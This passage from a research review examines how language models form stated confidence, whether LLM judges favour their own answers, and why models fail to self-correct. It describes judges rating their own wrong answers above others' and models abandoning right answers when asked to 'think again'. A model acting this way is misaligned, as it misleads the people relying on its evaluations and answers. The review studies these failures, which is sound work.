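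3. In layers 30 to 36, the assessment reaches the colon, either directly or through the tokens in between.
4. The last layers turn it into a word or a number.

Steering changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token just after the line break, although a probe could decode confidence there too. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and copying in the other direction raised it, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

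To trace how information moves through the network, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, and blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%. The model therefore seems to do little of its assessment at the colon.

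Information about the answer also reaches the rating through tokens other than the line break. In the full prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disabling the line break had no more effect than the control, probably because the end of the written reasoning contained the same information.

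These results mean that the network forms this kind of rating by reading the answer, so the answer's presence necessarily affects the rating. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, confidence fell to the lowest level, so removing the answer doesn't reveal an unbiased rating. An unbiased model would still read the answer, but would rate the same words equally whether the context attributed them to itself or to someone else.

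The researchers also point out that activations depend only on the tokens so far, so an answer pasted into the prompt produces the same activations as the same answer written by the model after the same text. Any effect of ownership must come from the tokens, such as a turn marker, the word "you" or the style of the answer. A turn marker before the answer can change the assessment at the line break, but a later sentence about who wrote the answer can only change how the network uses that assessment.

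When a prompt lists the possible answers, much of the confidence can form before the model picks one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four options and probed the last token before its answer. The activations there explained 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated and 58% in its token-probability confidence. Before an open trivia answer, activations at the corresponding token explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, and steering them had no effect. The model can't assess an answer that is not yet in the text the way it can assess four options it has read. Hiding the answer therefore leaves a meaningful confidence to measure in the latitude task, but probably much less in open-ended questions.

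### What stated confidence predicts

A confidence rating should indicate whether an answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it instead indicates how ready a model is to stand by the answer. In phase 1, a model answered a question and, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be correct. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In phase 2, the prompt showed the question again with "your previous answer", and the model chose between giving that answer to a user and abstaining.

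Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, verbal confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token-probability confidence, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. In reasoning models this advantage disappeared, and verbal confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

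The 0.16 gap could appear even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below some threshold, the estimate will predict the decision to abstain almost perfectly, but it will predict correctness only as well as the model can judge its own answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

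Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit, and verbal confidence as a second-order judgement in Fleming and Daw's sense. But the rating and the decision both came from prompts that showed the model an answer and identified it as the model's own, while the token probabilities came from a prompt without an answer. The remainder may therefore include any reaction to seeing that answer, such as choice-supportive bias. The experiment can't separate this reaction from a general readiness to commit because the prompts always attributed the answer to the model.

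In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, even though the model had not yet processed any mention of abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so activations could move towards commitment without moving towards correctness, as might happen when confidence is inflated.

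Kumaran concludes that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has answered, because a probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68. But the end of the question comes before the list of options as well as the answer, so some of the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 may come from reading the options. In the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, confidence was almost unreadable at the end of the question and clearly readable once the model had processed the options. A probe at the last token before the answer would show how much the answer itself adds.

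### From confidence to action

Any confidence a model gains from seeing its own answer matters more if confidence also guides what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating questions that models had already answered, with abstaining added as a fifth option. The new prompt did not show the earlier answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its first-round confidence, measured from token probabilities, was a far better predictor of which questions it would skip than their difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

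The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence one. Because the model also answered many more questions under the high-confidence push, wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions.

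In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the steering effect, and a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence accounted for 26.2%. This split is less informative than it appears. The researchers built the steering direction from trials where the model strongly or weakly preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the direction included a preference for answering. Their measure of the change in confidence also included the probability of the abstain option, which is nearly the outcome they wanted to explain.

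The steering test in Gemma 4 31B avoids the first problem because Kumaran built the steering direction from phase 1, where the model could not abstain. He took the difference between answers with high and low verbal confidence and removed the component it shared with token-probability confidence. He added the result at the last token of the phase 2 prompt on 200 new questions. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the corresponding direction for token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

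Something specific to verbal confidence can therefore affect whether a model keeps its answer. This result comes from one model, because Kumaran didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3 27B, whose two confidence directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

### Are commitment and confidence the same thing?

A model can settle on an answer before the answer appears in its output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B, a small model, fill in five-line templates for simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The last line gave the verdict. At each earlier token, they calculated the log-odds of the model continuing with "yes" or "no":

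$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They counted the model as committed from the point where $\delta$ favoured the final answer by at least 2, a probability of 0.88, and did not change sign before the verdict. On average, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came about 37 to 54 tokens into the response.

Part of this lead comes from the template. In the main task, the model writes whether the total is even or odd on the line before the verdict, which in effect gives the answer. The lead was shorter but still present in a stricter version of the experiment. In eight cases, the model also committed early to a wrong answer, an average of 18.6 tokens before stating it. Here, commitment means a stable preference for what to write next, which need not reflect how likely the answer is to be correct.

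In a reasoning model, commitment can also mean that it stops checking an answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. On average, the models proposed an answer about eight times before they stopped reasoning, but about 87% of their reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer. After proposing an answer, they often backtracked with a word such as "Wait".

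The researchers built one direction from high and low stated confidence, and another from final and earlier proposals. They then tested each on both behaviours. The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction. Stated confidence is on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
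|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers kept steering towards confidence after an early proposal, the models then made about four fewer proposals and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

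This suggests that confidence is one cause of stopping among others. Cheng and colleagues observed models giving up while mentioning how long they had already spent on a problem. However, the commitment direction may represent something narrower than commitment. In Olmo 3, it mainly favoured the marker that ends the reasoning and disfavoured words that continue it. A direction tied to those particular words would have little effect on a confidence rating, even if commitment and confidence were closely related.

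Another of their tests is closer to re-reading an answer. When a model was about to backtrack, the researchers added a sentence that confidently restated its answer. This made the models more likely to end their reasoning within 128 tokens, and the increase was larger than when the researchers steered a single token. A neutral sentence in the same place had between 39% and 67% as much effect. The confident sentence contained no new calculation, so text that sounds like the model's own conclusion can make it stop checking. The researchers didn't test whether the same sentence has this effect when the context attributes it to someone else.

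### The missing comparison

None of these five works compares the same answer presented as the model's own and as someone else's. In the experiments on verbal confidence, the prompt always attributed the answer to the model, and the work on early commitment and backtracking used text the model was writing. These works therefore show how a network assesses an answer and acts on that assessment, but they can't show whether the assessment changes when the answer is someone else's.

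A direct test could reuse the trivia prompts and change only the words before the answer, from "an answer you previously provided" to "an answer another model provided". Both versions would state the same accuracy for the model that gave the answer, so a difference in reliability could not explain a difference in confidence. If ownership affects the assessment itself, activations at the line break should lie further along the confidence direction in the "you" version. Copying the activations from the "another model" version into the "you" version should then lower the stated confidence.

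Researchers could then move the statement of who wrote the answer to after the line break. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the line break would be identical in both versions, and any remaining difference in confidence would have to arise after it. Researchers could also probe the activations for correctness and for the decision to commit. If the "you" version moved the activations towards commitment but not towards correctness, the model would be more ready to stand by its answer without any internal sign that the answer was more likely to be right.

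## Models judging their own text against other text

Researchers and companies often use a language model to grade models' answers, because having people read them all would be too slow and expensive. These grades determine which models lead a benchmark, and some training methods use them to train models. Usually the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, though it can also score a single answer or rank a longer list. Some of the answers may be its own, and a judge with self-preference rates those above others of equal quality.

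If a model becomes more confident in an answer when the same text is presented as its own, it is reacting to a sign of authorship. This is called self-attribution bias when the outcome is a rating. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over a different one. In most judging experiments, both answers appear in the user's message under neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and nothing tells the judge that it wrote either. If it still favours its own answer, the cause must be something in the text.

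### Recognition or familiarity

Much of this research goes back to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked it which was better and, in a separate request, which it had written. They presented every pair in both orders because order strongly affects such judgements. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order changed, and GPT-4 in 25%.

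GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, an ability researchers call self-recognition. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. If two models agreed about which of their summaries was better, their average preferences for their own would add up to 1. The totals were above 1, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. The better a trained version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same relationship.

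Training also made the models more decisive when they chose between two summaries. If a model already leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions, becoming more decisive in general will raise both scores without either tendency causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't prove the causal claim.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the judge finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens,

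$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to each token after reading everything before it. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens each had 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the words it considered likely.

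Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two models' responses. Most of the judges they tested chose the response with low perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to the judge, more often than people did. When perplexity was similar, whether the response was the judge's own made little difference for four of six open models. If perplexity explains the preference, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text, and would also favour equally predictable text from another source. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest apparent self-preference, and they compared existing responses instead of changing a response's perplexity while keeping its content.

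The headline figure for GPT-4, a bias score of 0.52, is also weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased judge can score higher. The score is the difference between how often GPT-4 agreed with people's votes for its own responses (94.5%) and how often it agreed with their votes for the other model's (42.5%). Suppose GPT-4's response was better in 95% of pairs and people voted for the better response 90% of the time. They would then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes would be mistaken. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, for a score of 0.67. By the same arithmetic, an unbiased model whose own responses are usually worse would get a negative score, and three of the eight models had negative scores.

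*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced just two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms, which made judges worse at recognising it, especially the more capable ones. However, a synonym the model didn't choose is usually a less predictable word, so the edit also makes the text less familiar. If self-preference drops after such an edit, either reduced recognition or reduced familiarity could explain it.

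In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, the models only selected from a fixed list, so their wording could not affect the scores. Their selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without authorship labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But most other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little for the comparison. The average advantage models gave their own selections fell to 0.003 points. Self-preference may therefore depend on wording, which both explanations would predict.

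### When the judge's answer really is better

Kimi's case illustrates the main objection to this research, which is that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Panickssery and colleagues did not control for the quality of the summaries and listed this as a limitation.

One way round the problem is to use questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. The researchers called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right and the other wrong, and harmful if the reverse was true.

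When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. On maths problems where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often, particularly on maths and factual questions.

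Chen and colleagues describe this as overconfidence in the models' own responses, but their experiment recorded verdicts, not confidence. There is a simpler reason for a model to choose its own wrong answer. If it couldn't solve a problem when it wrote the answer, it probably can't solve it as a judge either, so it might accept anyone's wrong answer to that problem.

For example, suppose a judge model and a rival answer 100 questions, with only the judge right on 70 and only the rival right on 30. The judge then picks its own answer 83 times, including 18 times when it was wrong. A perfect judge would have picked the same model's answers 70 times, so the excess is 13 points. We can then replace the judge's 30 wrong answers with wrong answers from a third model. If the judge picks 15 of these over the rival's correct answers, it is bad at judging such questions, and self-preference can explain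 only 3 of its 18 mistaken votes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this control to 37,448 comparisons. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two probabilities.

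| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Factual questions | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | -22.8 points |

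On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the comparisons lost statistical significance. The effect varied between models. Qwen2.5-72B still showed 10 to 20 points of excess self-preference on all three kinds of checkable task, although the maths figure is based on only 20 problems. GPT-4's result is the hardest to reconcile with the early research, because it comes from one of the news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. When GPT-5 judged GPT-4's summary to be the worse one, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for it than for another model's inferior summary.

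Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges' votes were about as uncertain for their own wrong answers as for others', and took this as evidence that noise drives the votes. Their measure of uncertainty, entropy, can't establish this, because it is the same whether a judge has a 70% or a 30% probability of voting for an answer. The subtraction is better evidence, but it may remove more than noise. If a judge favours any text that resembles its own, and the substitute answer resembles it, the subtraction also removes part of the familiarity effect. The 89.6% therefore applies to judges favouring their own text over similar failures by others, not to how much they favour familiar text in general.

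Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference, and some Qwen models showed more of it. Reasoning can make a judge better at spotting errors in any model's answers without making it less biased toward its own.

### Estimating the bias without an answer key

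Essays, advice and summaries have no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models responded to 596 prompts, three people rated every response, and the same models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}]$$

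Here $S$ is the human score, $a_j$ measures how generous judge $j$ is in general, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely it follows human opinion. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own text and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus it gives text by other models from the same developer's family. In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If people rate the judge's response and another response at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

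GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text when scoring, two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. The models with clear self-preference raised their own scores by only about 0.02, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so this was enough to change the order of two leading models.

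This method depends on accurate human scores. If the scores are noisy, they capture only part of the real difference in quality, and a strong model can appear to favor its own text when that text is simply better than its human score implies. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also point out that a judge may like a style that people don't care about and write in that style itself. The equation would count this as self-preference, even though the judge favors that style no matter who wrote the text.

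When a judge favours text by another model in its family, recognition of its own text can't easily explain the preference. Shared habits of style explain it better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to themselves. Using another model from the same family as the judge may therefore give little protection against this bias.

### Current models

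The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven, so that only the judge varied and not the answer.

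All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, at about 2.0, which accounts for most of its apparent favouritism. Its bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible, because its answers could rise only about one place. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons but still ranked its answers slightly higher than the others did, so a low rate of self-preference doesn't prove that a model is impartial.

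GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but gave them absolute scores 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge that scores every answer strictly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them first. This matters when comparing these results with confidence, which is also an absolute figure.

When the answer is held fixed, the model that wrote it rates it higher than other models do, but this doesn't show that its rating is wrong. If a model's standard for a good medical answer includes listing every exception, it will write such answers and rate them highly, and doctors might agree with it. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, so they could not check whether doctors agreed. Chae and colleagues used much the same logic but found no general advantage for a model's own selections. A plausible reason for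 the difference is that medical answers carry a model's wording and structure, while selections from a fixed list don't, but the two experiments also used different models.

Revealing the authors' names reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. So hiding names, as anonymised debate between models does, removes little of this kind of favouritism.

*Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes about a new model), describes a self-preference test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The shift in rating was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This test measures only the effect of the label, so a model could pass it and still rank its own unlabelled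 answers well above where other judges would put them, as the models in the medical experiment did.

### From preference to confidence

Self-preference is relative, so it is weak evidence of how confident a model is in its own answer. A model that assigns its own answer a 30% chance of being right and another model's answer 10% will prefer its own, even though it rates that answer as probably wrong. A model could also become far too confident in its answer after seeing it and still rank a better answer above it.

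The two biases can also have separate causes. A model that rates predictable text too highly will do so in both the assistant's turn and the user's. Familiarity might raise its confidence from 0.60 to 0.70 in both turns, and the experiments on ownership would then show no effect, because they measure the difference between the turns. Conversely, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in multiple-choice options placed in the assistant's turn, although the models had not written the options and had little style to recognise. Whether a model shows self-preference is therefore not evidence of whether seeing its own answer makes it more confident.

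Self-preference matters when someone moves an answer to a new conversation to get an impartial check. The move hides who wrote the answer, but the same model will still find the wording familiar. How much this matters depends on the task. In an experiment by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 separated its own working code patches from its broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, so familiarity can't have misled it much there. Judging a medical answer leaves more room for taste, so familiarity may have more influence.

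The control that Roytburg and colleagues used would also improve experiments on confidence. A model that states 90% confidence in its own wrong answer may be biased towards that answer or unable to detect the error. Showing it another model's wrong answer to the same question, in the same turn and with the same surrounding wording, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model also states 90% confidence in that answer, its confidence is not due to the answer being its own, and changing the apparent author will not help it find its mistake.

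## Tests of whether models correct their own answers

A model may fail to correct a mistake because seeing its own answer made it too confident, or because it doesn't know the right answer. In the second case, it would make the same mistake with its first answer hidden. Most experiments on self-correction recorded answers but not confidence, so their results often fit both explanations.

### Early hopes and negative results

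*Self-Refine* (2023) introduced a method in which one model writes a response, writes feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback. The model repeats the feedback and revision until it reaches a stopping condition. The method needs three prompts and no extra training. In one example, a model criticises its own reply to someone interested in table tennis for giving no information about the game, and then writes a more engaging one. If models can judge text better than they write it, this method should improve almost any text they produce.

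Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their reasoning using only their own judgement. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in context, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after two rounds | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two rounds |
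|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every score fell, but the last three models answered only 200 questions per task, so GPT-4 Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

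Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tasks, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising an answer once it was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Because right answers were never revised, even random guessing would have raised the score.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When asked to verify its answer, Llama 2 scored 58.0% on maths after one round instead of 43.5%, but this was still below its first score.

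Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the *Self-Refine* experiments. The task was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that every concept was required. The feedback prompt then asked what was missing, and the original gain from revision came largely from this clearer instruction. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

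*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a review of this research, found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some tasks unusually well suited to it.

### Why net accuracy hides so much

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recorded separately how often models changed right answers and how often they changed wrong ones. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on 187 yes-or-no questions about causes and 250 arguments to classify as valid or invalid. After each answer, they wrote "Please think again carefully". Because every question had only two options, changing a wrong answer always made it right. The following counts per 100 questions come from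 their published rates, and rounding makes some totals differ by one.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, causes | 67 | 9 | 8 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, arguments | 62 | 7 | 11 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, causes | 70 | 36 | 26 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, arguments | 66 | 55 | 33 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 2, causes | 68 | 54 | 32 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 2, arguments | 68 | 67 | 32 | 33 |

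The change in a model's accuracy doesn't show how many answers it changed. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by one point, but it had changed 17 answers. Accuracy would stay the same for a model that refused to change anything and for one that changed 30 right answers to wrong ones and 30 wrong answers to right ones, even though the first might be far too confident and the second hardly confident at all.

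Even the separate counts don't measure confidence, because a model can report high confidence and still change most of its answers. When Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4 Turbo for a confidence score from 0 to 100, it gave 100 for every argument, though it classified only 66% of them correctly. In another session, it changed 88% of its answers when asked to think again. Its token probabilities were also high, with a median above 0.995.

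### Giving up right answers on request

Mistral Large 2 changed nearly all its answers about arguments, whether they were right (98%) or wrong (99%). Inflated confidence can't explain this, because it would make a model keep its answers. A better explanation is that models treat a request to think again as a sign that the first answer was wrong, much as some overreact when an adviser disagrees. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an earlier experiment, also found that models performed worse when users challenged their answers.

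Pawitan and Holmes tested the wording of the request on the questions about causes. In a more neutral version, they told the model that they always ask it to double-check its answers. In a third version, they asked for a confidence score before making the neutral request. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | "Please think again carefully" | Neutral request | Neutral request after a confidence score |
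|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

The last column is closer to testing whether a model's own text makes it more committed. Mistral Large 2 almost stopped changing its answers once the conversation contained both its answer and its own statement of high confidence. It may have been staying consistent with that statement. But the confidence question also added an exchange that gave the model another chance to assess its answer, and Pawitan and Holmes did not test a confidence score that appeared to come from someone else.

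They also point out that this behaviour can mislead a user who already knows the answers. If the user asks GPT-4 Turbo to think again only when it has misclassified an argument, it will correct 98% of its mistakes and seem excellent at self-correction. The user won't see that it would also have abandoned 83% of its right answers. Any test that contains only wrong answers will miss this too.

### The self-correction blind spot

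In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), Tsui tested whether models fail to correct mistakes they can recognise. He put the same wrong answer in one of two places. In the external condition, it is in the user's message with the question, and the model replies. In the internal condition, it is in the assistant's turn, and the model continues writing from there.

For example, the question might be 1 + 1 and the inserted answer 3. When the user's message contained the error, a model corrected it and explained how to add. When the error was in its own turn, the model simply ended its response. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of correction that disappears when the error moves to the model's turn:

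$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

The blind spot counts as zero if the model never corrects the error in the user's turn. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of school maths problems when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn, a blind spot of 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few commercial models that then allowed this kind of prefill.

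Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with reasoning errors introduced by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors made by a language model. He also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy.

| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
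| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but usually didn't start correcting them.

Whether a model starts a correction depends on more than its confidence in the answer. Once the assistant's turn contains a complete answer, the usual next step is to end the turn, and a model may do that even when its confidence is low. In the external condition, the model has to write something, and a user who states that 1 + 1 is 3 practically invites a correction. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the role of the speaker from the position in the conversation, and he limits his claims accordingly. The experiments on ownership bias avoid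 this problem because both conditions end with an explicit question about the answer.

The success of "Wait" doesn't rule out inflated confidence, since GPT-4 Turbo gave up answers it had rated at 100 after an equally uninformative request. The benchmark also doesn't show that adding "Wait" is a safe remedy. It contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how many right answers the word would make models abandon.

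### Training data and the role of the speaker

Tsui thinks the blind spot arises because ordinary training examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight collections of training data. In four typical collections used to train models without extended reasoning, the median response contained none of these words. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

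He then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, more than 98% of which had nothing to do with maths. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On the school maths problems, the model's correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for users' errors. Both changes lower the blind spot ratio, but most of the improvement came from the model correcting more errors in its own turn.

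Tsui also experimented on the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He built a steering direction from the difference between the internal and external conditions, and subtracted it while the models processed errors in their own turn. On the school maths problems, this raised Llama's rate of right answers from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The studies of how models compute verbal confidence had not made this comparison of the same text in two roles. Tsui's result shows that a representation of the speaker's role affects whether a model corrects an error, but he didn't measure whether that representation also affects confidence.

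"Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. Its effect must therefore have another cause, probably that writers often reconsider what they have just said after using the word.

### Inserted errors and real ones

The main weakness of the 64.5% figure is that the model didn't make the errors itself. Tsui needed inserted errors to show that a model could correct an error but didn't. However, an inserted error is often one the model would never have made and can easily spot, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

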